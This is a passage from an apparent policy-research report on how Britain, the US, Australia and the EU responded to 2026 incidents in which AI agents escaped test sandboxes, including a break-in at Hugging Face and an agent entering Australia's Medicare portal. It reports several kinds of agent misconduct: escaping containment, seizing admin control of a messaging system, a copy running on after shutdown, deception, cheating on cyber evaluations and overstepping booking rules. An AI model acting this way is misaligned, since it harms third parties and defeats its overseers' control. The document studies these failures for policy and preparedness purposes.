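In the United States, advocates quickly put forward proposals. On July 27, six days after OpenAI's announcement, CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, called the incident a warning shot and set out four priorities: research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), management of risks inside companies, better flows of information to government, and a larger role for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates AI models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* reports that advocacy coalitions wrote to the White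 House and Congress asking for a federal investigation. The piece on Lieu's website argued for a "kill switch". These quick responses fit Kingdon's account well, because advocates had probably prepared most of these ideas earlier and now had an event to attach them to.

Congress also had bills they could use. On August 24, Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, gave the main speech at an event on containment failures at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another think tank. Kelley (2026) reported the same day, in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, that Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing AI agents to the FRONTIER Act, an existing bill on advanced AI. He also wanted a committee to amend the bill and vote on it in September.

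Republican Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI. Solender and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported on September 10 that he had sent the company 16 questions and given it until October 1 to answer. Hawley called OpenAI's handling of the test "reckless" and complained that its report had left out important details. His subcommittee oversees disaster management, so loss of control reached some of the legislators responsible for emergency preparedness. But his questions were about what OpenAI had done, and they could not establish whether any federal agency was ready for the next incident. A Senate hearing followed on September 30. In October, CBS News reported that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, had demanded documents from Anthropic and OpenAI, including records of safety incidents.

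By December 4 none of this had produced a law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), a Transformer article, compares three major proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. A revised FRONTIER Act from Representative Lori Trahan would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

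All three bills mainly concern what companies may develop and release. Even if Congress passed one, the federal government would still need a plan for an agent that had already escaped. A regulator could later help write that plan, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's changes after Three Mile Island suggest, but these bills would first have to create the regulator.

### Australia and the European Union

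Australia had begun some relevant work before it learned of the Medicare breach. Albanese announced a National AI Plan in July, according to SBS's *'Literally terrifying'*. On August 10, journalists reported that an AI assistant had broken a gym's booking rules and removed another customer from a waiting list. The next day, almost eight weeks after the Medicare breach, Australia's cybersecurity and intelligence agency used the story to promote guidance it had already written on AI agents (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026).

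The government ordered a rapid review in September. In early October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to members of Parliament (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*). On November 10 the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations but did not publish the findings behind them. It also announced plans for an AI safety regulator, which ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) describes as a response to the breach.

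The headlines went a little further than the recommendations. The Express Tribune ran a Reuters report on the plans as *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026). But the third recommendation, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), was that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", which it could accept in full and still decide against a mandate. Mandatory reporting would directly address what went wrong in June, when the government depended on OpenAI to tell it that an agent had been in government systems. Ministers are also weighing a criminal offence of failing to prevent an AI incident.

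The European Union already had a law, the AI Act, which since August 2, 2026 has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their providers. The Next Web reported in October that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models. On December 4 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly within the month. Some lawyers argue that the Act exempts research, and the agents escaped during research. If they are right, the Commission has only weak powers over the tests in which most of these failures occurred, despite its strong powers over the models that companies sell.

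### Which responses the incidents caused

| Date in 2026 | Response | Timing | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 30 | UK: £115 million, partly for responding to agent incidents | Before any disclosure | Preparedness: a budget line |
| July and August | US: think-tank proposals, public letters and events | After Hugging Face | Attention |
| August 2 | EU: new powers over AI models | After Hugging Face, on a date fixed in 2024 | Law |
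| August 24 | US: containment rules proposed for the FRONTIER Act | After Hugging Face | Agenda |
| September 7 | UK: written statement | After Hugging Face and AISI | Agenda |
| September 10 | US: Hawley's investigation | After Hugging Face and researchers' warnings | Agenda |
| October 12 | UK: loss of control, response and near-miss measures | After all three | Agenda, with a response plan in progress |
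| October 24 | UK: £415 million for testing, biosecurity and cyber defence | After all three | Budget lines, mostly for other purposes |
| November 10 | Australia: 18 recommendations and a planned regulator | After Medicare | Agenda, possibly leading to law |
| December 4 | EU: formal investigations reportedly planned | After all three | Enforcement of existing law |

The only money for responding to agent incidents came before the incidents, so they cannot have prompted it. In his September statement, Narayan described the incidents and then mentioned the £115 million under the words "the Government is already acting". That is accurate, but a reader who did not know about the June plan could easily mistake the money for a response to the incidents. AISI's tests are a more plausible cause. Narayan cites the institute's finding in May that the length of cyber tasks models could reliably complete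 had doubled every five months since late 2024. The plan was long awaited, so officials may have settled on the AI programmes well before June.

The incidents may still have changed what the money is for. The June summary referred broadly to mitigating the risks from autonomous agents, while the September statement described a capability to respond to incidents. Officials may have chosen that purpose from the start and explained it only later, but a minister who has just reported a series of incidents has a good reason to emphasize responding to them.

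Subramanyam's proposal is the best American evidence that the Hugging Face incident had its own effect. In August, he asked for new language on containment, which was what had failed. Later responses are much harder to attribute to the incident alone, because in early September several researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that AI could kill everyone. One post by Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee, had 175 million views by the end of the month, according to Ahmed (2026), in *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’*. Hawley mentioned both the warnings and the break-in in his letter to OpenAI, and Solender and Curi linked the growing concern in Congress to the researchers.

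Hawley had also taken up the subject long before the incident. His bill with Richard Blumenthal, which defines loss of control, dates from September 2025. He was a policy entrepreneur with a bill already written, and the incident gave him an occasion to act. The incident still had some effect, because the records he demanded were about that particular event.

The link is clearest in Australia. The government ordered the review because of the breach, and the recommendation on reporting closely matches the failure. Even there, work was already in progress when the incident happened. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reported on September 25 that new AI laws would start in 2027 and might include mandatory reporting of breaches. The new regulator is the measure that most plausibly resulted from the breach, though other governments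 and campaigners had been calling for AI regulators for years.

In most of these cases, the incidents changed the content or urgency of policy work that was already under way. They brought containment into the debate on a bill, added loss of control to the plans for a cybersecurity law, and put reporting near the top of an Australian list. None of them has been shown to have started a new preparedness programme. The Swiss floods followed a similar pattern.

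### Why Britain and the United States differed

The most obvious difference between Britain and the United States is their leaders' positions on AI risk. Ahmed reports that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the United Nations that AI companies were a "multiplier of risk". President Donald Trump called talk of AI risk a hoax and warned that slowing American companies would help China. The White House reportedly urged other members of the G20 group of large economies to take a "hands off" approach to global rules. In Kingdon's terms, the problem and the solutions were much the same in both countries, but the politics stream was favourable only in Britain.

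Trump's administration supported some oversight. An executive order in June had already sought early government access to the best models, according to Lawfare. But that access was for testing models before release, and a president who thinks the danger is a hoax has little reason to rehearse a response to it.

A change of leadership may also have helped in Britain. Keir Starmer's government published the defence plan, and Burnham had replaced him as prime minister by September. Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, told an audience in October that Burnham had given him a seat in the cabinet because AI was important. New governments want new policies, so some of the autumn measures might have appeared without any incident. But the June money came from Starmer's government and Burnham's kept it, so interest in the subject did not depend on one prime minister.

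Britain also had an institution that had taken responsibility for the problem. AISI employs more than a hundred technical experts and had experienced an incident itself, so ministers did not rely entirely on a company's account of what agents could do. The United States has a comparable body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but CNAS thought the center needed to grow. British officials were in a similar position to the Swiss agencies before the 2005 flood.

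The comparison also favours Britain unfairly because British ministers chose to build a response team, which places no burden on AI companies. American legislators proposed requiring approval before a model is released, which would burden companies heavily and is likely to attract more opposition, especially as the companies involved in the summer's incidents are American. A British government with a majority can also fund a programme and announce it the same day, whereas an American bill must pass both chambers of Congress and usually needs the president's signature.

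The two countries' legislatures differ much less than their governments do. The International Bar Association reports that the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights has called for a single AI oversight body with legal powers. That proposal is not law either, and it grew out of concerns about deepfakes and biometric data rather than escaped agents. Neither country has passed a law because of the incidents. The difference is that the British government has money and officials for a response. It had the money before July, so the incidents cannot explain why Britain was ahead, though they gave it a reason to continue.

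### Whether attention has lasted

Birkland allows two years before judging an event, and by early December less than five months had passed since Hugging Face's announcement. So far, officials have not lost interest. The Australian government made its main announcement about eight weeks after learning of the breach, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) later cited official emails and texts that showed delays and worries in Canberra. Congress still had competing bills in December, and the European Commission was reportedly preparing to act.

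Part of the reason is that the incidents continued. Fortune reported on September 26 that OpenAI agents had escaped from a test environment again and that the company was pausing training for a second time. Ministers could also cite failures in other countries. In October, Narayan warned that an attack on Britain like the one in Australia was "likely, if not inevitable", Woollacott reported. American officials cited the Tokyo subway attack in the same way, although that attack was deadly.

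It is harder to tell what people are still paying attention to. During the autumn, the public argument moved from escaped agents to extinction, jobs and the race with China. When Fortune asked Narayan about extinction in September, he said he was much more focused on everyday cybersecurity, though he was also concerned about models that go beyond what they were asked to do. The October Budget reflects those priorities. If loss of control stays on the agenda mainly as a branch of cybersecurity, it will benefit from established agencies and a bill close to becoming law. But officials may then prepare well for agents that break into networks while doing very little to prepare for agents they cannot switch off.

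Nobody has yet published a count of parliamentary or newspaper mentions of these incidents like DeLeo and colleagues' count for COVID-19, so any claim that attention is rising or falling rests on selected examples. Downs would expect interest to fall once people learn what a solution costs, but the bills that would impose large costs have not come to a vote. Britain has not yet had to use its response capability in an emergency. Two tests will come in 2027, when Australia's AI laws start and Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, which Burnham has promised to use for AI.

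## How the meaning of an AI incident is contested

Kapko (2026) reports in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* that Senator Hawley's September letter to OpenAI blamed reckless leadership but also asked, "Who is held liable when AI goes rogue?" Hawley was offering more than one explanation of the same break-in, and each calls for a different response. A court or regulator can make the company pay if its managers were reckless, but if an AI system went rogue in spite of them, someone needs a way to stop the next one. Political scientists use the term "framing" for presenting an event in a way that implies a particular cause, culprit and remedy. Framing can affect whether an incident leads to an emergency plan, a lawsuit or a technical standard.

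### How people assign a cause and a culprit

The political scientist Deborah Stone argued that people do not treat a bad condition as a political problem until somebody explains convincingly who or what caused it. Her article on these "causal stories", published in Political Science Quarterly (1989), sorts them by whether anyone acted on purpose and whether they wanted the result. Stories of accident involve neither a purposeful act nor a wanted result, while stories of intent involve both. Negligence belongs to the stories Stone called inadvertent, in which people acted on purpose but did not want the result, although they perhaps should have foreseen it.

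Stone also described mechanical causes, in which people act through something that has no will of its own. Maricopa Community Colleges' *Developing Causal Stories* quotes her description of such things as "designed, programmed, or trained by humans to produce certain consequences". One example is Hawaii's false missile alert in 2018. A person made the mistake, but officials blamed the slow correction on a flaw in the alert system. An AI agent only partly fits this category, because OpenAI wanted its agents to exploit weaknesses in software, but not at Hugging Face. Hardly anyone accuses the company of intending the attack, so the argument is mostly about how far its managers could have foreseen and prevented it.

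Shanto Iyengar, another American political scientist, studied how news coverage affects whom people hold responsible. FrameWorks Institute's *Episodic vs. Thematic Stories* (2017) explains his distinction between episodic coverage, which focuses on one person or event, and thematic coverage, which describes trends and the conditions behind them. Springer and Harwood (2023) summarise his experiments on crime, poverty and unemployment. Respondents were more likely to blame the poor when coverage of poverty focused on particular poor people, whereas after thematic coverage they blamed factors such as failed government programmes or the economy. Iyengar argued in *Framing Responsibility for Political Issues* (1996) that television's reliance on episodic stories weakens the accountability of elected officials, because viewers think about what private people did instead of what the government failed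 to do.

*How Citizens Think about National Issues* (Iyengar, 1989) separates responsibility for causing a problem from responsibility for treating it. For example, a voter can blame OpenAI for the break-in and still expect the government to deal with the next one. Framing does not always have a clear effect, however. Simmons (2019) tested episodic and thematic accounts of police shootings and got inconclusive results, while people's race and ideology made a significant difference to whom they blamed. Most people have weaker opinions about AI agents than about the police, so framing may matter more for AI, at least until political parties take sides.

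*Crisis exploitation* (Boin, 't Hart and McConnell, 2009) argues that governments and their critics both try to shape how people understand a crisis, so that they can escape blame, strengthen their position and promote the policies they already favour. Some may call the event an unfortunate incident with no wider lessons. Others see it as a threat to arrangements that basically work and need defending, or as an opportunity to expose bad arrangements and replace them. *From crisis to reform?* (Boin and 't Hart, 2022) adds that defenders of the status quo tend to blame outside forces, such as the weather or unforeseeable technology, whereas reformers describe the crisis as a symptom of older faults. Boin and 't Hart think it is hard to predict which account will win.

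The theory assumes that people respond to events, but some make the same arguments whatever happens. MILAB (2025), a Hungarian research laboratory, summarises a study of how legislators in Austria, Germany, Hungary and the United States used migration and COVID-19 to argue for illiberal policies. Their use of these arguments did not closely follow the number of asylum seekers or COVID-19 casualties. Some campaigners for and against AI regulation probably behave the same way, so heated debate after an incident does not prove that the incident changed anyone's mind.

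### Four readings of the 2026 incidents

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, saw the Hugging Face break-in as a sign of wider loss of control. Toner (2026) wrote that AI developers had long expected something like it and that the world's best scientists and engineers "still don't know how to prevent it". If she is right, a better-run test would only have postponed the problem. The think tank CNAS similarly described a growing imbalance between what AI systems can do and how reliably people can control them.

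Others gave reasons to expect more such incidents. In NYU Tandon's *What Went Wrong*, the computer scientist Justin Cappos explains that AI models pursue a goal by any available means unless trained not to, and that competition gives companies little reason to add safety controls voluntarily. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, thinks such behaviour by models increases with their competence and has nothing to do with malice. It cites research by the AI Security Institute in which every leading model tested cheated during cybersecurity evaluations.

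*Focusing Attention, Defocusing Policy* (Galanis, Ricchiuti and Tippet, 2026) models voters as giving too much weight to a climate disaster as evidence about a hidden hazard. People might read too much into an AI agent's escape in the same way, although the alliance's argument also rests on repeated tests. Under the alliance's reading, the natural response is to plan for failures of control that careful companies cannot rule out. Emergency planners would do this work, with help from institutes that test AI. The same reading can also support limits on development, which would be prevention rather than preparedness.

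The case for corporate negligence starts from what OpenAI's staff knew. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026), by four technology policy specialists, sets out a 64-day sequence of events. Staff saw warning signs in late May, and the company's monitoring then raised two alarms before the break-in. On June 27, an alert led researchers to the agents' message board, but staff advised that the test did not have to stop. On July 5, another alert revealed that agents had gained administrator-level control of the software they used to communicate, and OpenAI resumed the test two days later after partial repairs. Even after confirming its models' part in the attack, OpenAI took three days to shut down the research models, and it found a last copy still running on July 29.

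About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and some 700 of them took part in the break-in. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that there is no evidence the agents were beyond human control. They warn that investigators who begin with the model's behaviour "risk building the company's defense for it". They mean this warning for the Senate, the Federal Trade Commission and the state attorneys general already looking into the incident, and they propose holding the company legally accountable for ordinary failures of its safeguards.

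Some of this evidence is ambiguous. The delay in shutting everything down could be due to poor management, or to the difficulty of stopping hundreds of agents, even for the company that built them. Outsiders cannot easily tell which. Nguyen and colleagues point out that nearly everything known about the incident comes from OpenAI, Hugging Face and one independent review, which did not assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked.

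Many security engineers attribute the break-in to a badly configured test. *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (Horatau, 2026) calls it an operational failure that reveals little about AI. OpenAI had isolated the agents from one another and from the internet, but every agent could reach a shared component that had network access. Designers of web browsers and similar software have learned over some 30 years to assume that attackers will eventually escape any sandbox (a closed environment for running untrusted code), so they add further barriers and monitoring to limit the damage. In Newstex's *From simulation to reality*, Andrew Chipman, a security compliance director, argues that OpenAI should have physically separated the test from the public internet. In *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026), the engineer Daniel Alabi thinks OpenAI relied on its initial risk assessment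 when it should have repeated the assessment each time the agents gained new abilities.

These specialists describe faults that a technical standard could address, and a body such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation could write one. Their explanation fits the Hugging Face incident better than it fits the other incidents. The AI Security Institute had allowed internet access, so no barrier failed there, and the agent that entered the Medicare portal was not in a hacking test.

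OpenAI's first statements presented the break-in as a cybersecurity problem. Common Dreams quotes the company's description of "a new kind of security incident", which it expected to become more common as models with such skills spread. There was evidence for this. The programmer Simon Willison notes in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already solved 157 of the 898 problems in the test OpenAI was using, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had solved 120. He also argues that unequal access to capable models makes it harder to secure software.

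If criminals will soon have similar agents, it matters less why these escaped. Potential victims need to find and fix their weaknesses sooner, and national cybersecurity agencies need to help them. OpenAI's researchers gave defenders much the same advice at the Black Hat security conference. The advice may be good, but it also shifts part of the responsibility from the company that ran the test to everyone with a network. Kapko reports that by September a company spokesperson was calling the incident a warning about increasingly capable AI "across the industry". In Iyengar's terms, the company had adopted a thematic account of the incident, whereas an episodic account would blame OpenAI alone.

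### Which readings lead to an emergency plan

| Reading | What failed | Who would probably act | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider loss of control | Methods for controlling capable AI | Emergency planners and AI testing institutes | Response plans, powers to shut systems down, limits on development |
| Corporate negligence | OpenAI's management | Courts, consumer regulators and state attorneys general | Damages, penalties and orders to change practices |
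| Badly configured test | The test environment | Standards bodies and AI testing institutes | Rules for isolating and monitoring tests |
| Cybersecurity problem | Defences of networks and software | National cybersecurity agencies | Faster repairs, better tools for defenders and help during attacks |

Interpreting an incident as a loss of control leads most directly to emergency planning, but in most countries no agency is responsible for AI emergencies. Interpreting it as a cybersecurity incident may produce a plan sooner because the agencies, laws and duty officers already exist. Britain has taken this approach, but such a plan may be much less useful against an AI agent that has caused damage using permissions someone gave it.

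The two readings are easy to combine. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, a policy memo, treats the break-in as a problem of controlling and containing AI systems that are good at hacking. This combination is probably the most practical one for people who want preparedness plans to cover loss of control, because cybersecurity officials can accept it without first agreeing about extinction risk.

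An incident blamed on negligence can also lead to planning. After the Exxon Valdez spill, which had an obvious culprit, Congress required tanker owners to plan for the worst case. It could require AI companies to write and rehearse plans for escaped agents, but the government would still need its own plans for an agent that had reached a hospital or power station. Lawsuits may also make companies more cautious about what they disclose, leaving emergency planners with less information.

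Reading the incident as a badly configured test still gives governments a reason to plan, even though it seems the reading least favourable to planning, since nobody needs a national response to a mistake that engineers know how to avoid. If designers should expect every sandbox to fail eventually, as Horatau holds, a government should also expect some company's sandbox to fail and prepare to limit the damage outside it.

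### Evidence on how framing affects AI policy

Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, counted 274 references to focusing events and 294 to indicators in 63 federal AI strategy documents from 2016 to 2020. By his measure, nearly 96 per cent of the events and 84 per cent of the indicators concerned traditional matters such as the economy, technical progress and military competition. Although 57 of the documents discussed ethics, only 10 mentioned a scandal, disaster or protest. Officials were evidently willing to discuss the harms of AI in general terms without citing cases in which it had harmed anyone.

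Schiff defined a focusing event much more broadly than Birkland did, including technical advances and experts' warnings. That makes the near absence of scandals and disasters more striking. But he coded the documents alone, so nobody checked whether a second reader would have classified them the same way. Almost all the documents came from the executive branch, and legislators may have paid more attention to scandals.

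*Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) compared 4.9 million public tweets about AI from 2017 to 2019 with 1,477 tweets by members of Congress and 5,773 New York Times articles. In a week when public tweeting about AI was one standard deviation higher, members of Congress posted about 1.5 more tweets on the subject, or 22 per cent above their average. The increase was 20 per cent for tweets about innovation and 13 per cent for tweets about ethics, though the increase for ethics was not statistically significant.

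That last result does not show that Congress ignored the public's ethical concerns, because members posted only 413 tweets about the ethics of AI in three years, and even a real effect would have been hard to detect in so few. People who tweet about AI also do not represent the public as a whole. Still, advocates might have slightly more success describing an AI incident in terms of its costs to business.

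In Britain, a change in framing seems to have affected policy even without a harmful event. *Generative AI, generating crisis* (Cheung, 2025) examines British policy after companies released powerful AI models such as ChatGPT in late 2022 and early 2023, which led to widespread talk of "existential threats" to humanity. Cheung finds that the government changed its approach to AI governance in response to this perceived crisis and to the framing of AI as a threat. A product launch is not a disaster in Birkland's sense, so this is some evidence that an alarming story can affect policy in some of the ways a disaster does. However, the study analyses ideas in policy, and this method cannot fully separate the effect of the story from that of the new technology itself or of ministers' other ambitions.

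Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) is the only one of these studies to use an incident from 2026. It describes focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, in which participants turned a dial while listening to a message to show how they felt about each part. Engagious held one round on July 28 and 29 and another on August 13 and 20. Its summary does not give the number of participants or name a sponsor.

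In the first round, the script argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with a simple account of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped, hacked others and acted deceptively. Engagious reports that the change had "a sizable persuasive effect" and that participants no longer regarded talk of future dangers as fearmongering.

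The comparison is suggestive, but it is not a controlled experiment, because Engagious also changed other parts of the script between rounds. It replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with a claim that AI is dehumanising, and it admitted that the risks sounded like science fiction. Without numbers, readers cannot judge how large the effect was or how much the groups differed by chance. The script also presented only the loss-of-control interpretation, so the comparison does not show how people would have reacted to an engineer explaining that OpenAI had set up its test badly.

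Most participants had not heard of the Hugging Face incident before their session, although it had been public for weeks. The incident fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event fairly well, yet these participants learned of it only when somebody told them, and that person could choose how to frame it. Participants in the first round also supported all six policies in the script, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies included mandatory incident reporting and a "kill switch" for turning off AI in a crisis, but not a government response plan. Fear may matter less in winning support for specific measures than advocates tend to assume.

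### Whether repeated incidents build pressure or dull it

An isolated incident can fit all four readings, but later incidents may make some of them less plausible. If only OpenAI's agents had escaped, one company's mistakes could have explained it. That explanation became less plausible once Anthropic, Meta and the AI Security Institute had also reported failures, under different managers and in different test environments. But with repeated incidents, people may also get used to news of escaped agents and stop paying attention.

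O'Donovan (2017), in *An Assessment of Aggregate Focusing Events, Disaster Experience, and Policy Change*, studied when American states adopted policies for buying out flood-prone land. She expected the accumulation of floods to matter more than the rarity of any single flood, because repeated experience makes it easier to agree on the problem and what to do about it. Using indices that covered the ten years before each policy change, she found support for the classic idea that a single event can trigger change. She also found that the combined events of the previous three years mattered, but she calls this result exploratory.

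*Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* (2026) makes the opposing argument. It proposes that the flood of information, misinformation and political conflict during COVID-19 made people less responsive to later disasters. The study used Google searches to measure public interest in 18 hurricanes over a year, six each from before, during and after the pandemic. Interest was significantly lower during and after the pandemic. However, 18 storms is a small sample, and hurricanes differ greatly in where they strike and how much damage they do. People may also have started getting storm news without searching Google.

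The two studies are compatible, because O'Donovan measured what state governments did and the hurricane study measured what the public searched for. Specialists could learn from a series of events that everyone else has stopped following. The Swiss flood of 1987, which changed national policy without unusual press coverage, suggests that this can happen. Each AI incident might likewise get fewer headlines than the last while officials become more convinced that they need a plan.

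To find out, researchers would need a dated list of AI agent incidents, with a score for the severity of each. The score would have to reflect what the agent could have done, since the actual harm has nearly always been small. They would also need to record the response to each incident, and could then estimate a relationship of this form:

log(expected response) = a + b × severity + c × similar incidents in the previous three years

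A positive c means that an incident gets a bigger response than an equally serious one earlier in the series, which supports accumulation, while a negative c means that people are becoming numb. Researchers should estimate c once for public attention, using searches and news stories, and again for official action, using the markers of preparedness. If c were negative for the public and positive for officials, each theory would be right about one group. Because the number of past incidents always grows with time, researchers would also need to compare countries with different histories. Australia, for example, has had an agent inside a government system, while most countries have not.

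Existing records are not good enough to show whether AI agents are becoming less reliable. CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, which draws on the AI Incident Database, reports that harmful incidents have surged as more people use AI. But the database covers many kinds of harm, including deliberate misuse, and reports can also increase because more people are looking. Researchers would need to know how much work agents were doing as well as how often they failed. Companies also know of incidents that outsiders don't. An OpenAI employee told TIME, in a remark quoted by CNAS, that related incidents had "been happening for a while" inside the company. As long as disclosure is mostly voluntary, a fall in reported incidents could mean that agents have become safer or that companies have become more careful about what they admit.

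## Evaluations, reports, hearings and exercises in place of a disaster

As long as companies decide which AI incidents outsiders hear about, governments need other reasons to prepare. Test results, expert reports, hearings, public warnings and exercises can each supply one. A disaster has several effects at once, and a substitute may be able to produce one or two of them.

### What a disaster does

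A disaster proves that a harm is possible, so people stop arguing over whether it is science fiction. Officials and the public learn of it at about the same time, so nobody can decide in private how to describe it. People ask who is responsible for the damage and who should deal with the next event. Officials are also under pressure to act quickly, because they will have to explain themselves if they do nothing after people have died.

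Proof and shared knowledge mainly help get a problem onto the agenda. Responsibility and urgency matter more for turning it into a plan, because a planner needs an agency to act and a reason to finish this year. Disasters do not establish all four well. People may argue for years about who was to blame, and urgency can push legislators to act before they know what went wrong, as happened after September 11.

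### Evaluations as indicators

An evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. When researchers repeat the same kind of test on successive models, the results become an indicator. In the AI Security Institute's cyber tests, for example, the length of task that models could reliably complete doubled every five months from late 2024. Researchers usually measure the length of a task by how long a skilled person would need for it. If L₀ is the length at the start and t is the number of months since then, the trend is:

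L(t) = L₀ × 2^(t/5)

At this rate, the length of tasks that models can complete grows about 5.3-fold a year, or roughly twelvefold over the 18 months to May 2026. Legislation is much slower. California's governor signed the AI safety law SB 53 in September 2025, and the state's first public summary of AI incidents under it is due by January 2027, 15 months later. If the trend holds, task length will double three times in those 15 months, making it eight times as long.

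Gradual change has no point at which it becomes an emergency, but AI companies have created something like the pandemic's death-toll milestones by setting thresholds in advance. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes several from early 2025. Google reported that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model had passed an early-warning threshold for helping with serious cyberattacks. Anthropic saw a "substantial probability" that its next model would need stronger safeguards against weapons misuse, and added them to Claude Opus 4 three months later. Crossing a threshold resembles an event because it has a date and calls for a decision. But the company usually sets the threshold, runs the test and chooses when to publish, so officials and the public learn only what it tells them.

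These tests mostly measure whether a model could help someone do harm, rather than whether its developer could keep control of it. Bommasani and colleagues also found growing evidence on control, including signs that models can often tell when someone is testing them. This makes test results a weaker indicator, because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than elsewhere.

An evaluation that goes wrong may show that harm is possible more convincingly than one that goes as planned. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills, and few people outside the field would have noticed the test score. Ordinary results can still influence officials who already follow them, as the AI Security Institute's findings may have done before Britain's June funding.

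### The American interventions of June 2026

The strongest American intervention of the year also came before the break-in became public. In June an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" to give the government access to top AI models up to 30 days before release. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

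No known disaster prompted these actions. OpenAI's agents were already leaving one another messages, but the company had not told the public. The new models' capabilities were the most likely cause. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) cites the "regulatory response to Mythos", Anthropic's model with strong hacking skills, as an example of the federal government taking the lead on a serious national security concern.

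It is still unclear whether a particular test result, a warning from the company or fear of foreign rivals was decisive. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Export controls are usually meant to keep technology away from certain users, so the officials who used them were probably more worried about who might use the models than about the models acting on their own.

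A demonstrated capability can apparently create urgency, even under a president who calls talk of AI risk a hoax. But in this case the urgency led to efforts to control the release of models, and withdrawing a model from sale does not give any agency a plan for dealing with one that has escaped.

### From the California report to SB 53

In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers of the most advanced AI to assess whether their products could cause mass deaths, undergo yearly outside audits and maintain a kill switch. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, eight members of Congress from California had written to Newsom calling the concerns behind the bill "hypothetical". Newsom then asked three experts to lead a study of how the state should govern AI, and that study became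 the California report.

Bommasani and colleagues argue that policymakers can act before harm is observed. They count historical comparisons, simulations and adversarial tests as evidence, and point out that nobody has to see a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do great damage. The comparison has limits, because physicists can calculate the effects of an explosion from well-tested theory, and nobody has an equivalent theory of when people would lose control of an AI system. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that some experts expect large-scale harm within months and others think it is decades away.

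One of its historical cases, the Morris worm of 1988, is closer to an escaped AI agent. Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program meant to count the computers on the internet. It copied itself out of his control and compromised between 5 and 10 per cent of connected machines within a day. The worm showed that harm was possible, the press covered it heavily and a court convicted Morris, but policymakers made no structural reforms to fix the underlying security weaknesses. Bommasani and colleagues use the case to argue for acting while a policy window is open.

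The final report recommended more transparency, protection for whistleblowers, outside evaluation and a system for reporting harmful events. Wiener had introduced SB 53 in January 2025, five months before the report came out. A California Assembly committee analysis describes the bill as an attempt to implement the report's recommendations. The report gave the existing bill a respectable basis and a form that the governor could accept, which is a good example of what Kingdon called softening up. Wiener had left out the audits and the kill switch, and *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened the law. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025.

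California passed SB 53, a law on catastrophic AI risk, without an AI catastrophe. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify* that the law inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. They describe it as a way to generate evidence that policymakers lack, which is one function a disaster would otherwise serve.

### Why California's reporting duty did not apply

SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days, or within 24 hours if harm is imminent, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. The statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires little more than the date, a short description and the reasons the incident qualifies. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* adds that large developers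 must also send summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. Cal OES receives these reports and summaries through its cybersecurity centre, so California, like Britain, handles loss of control close to cybersecurity.

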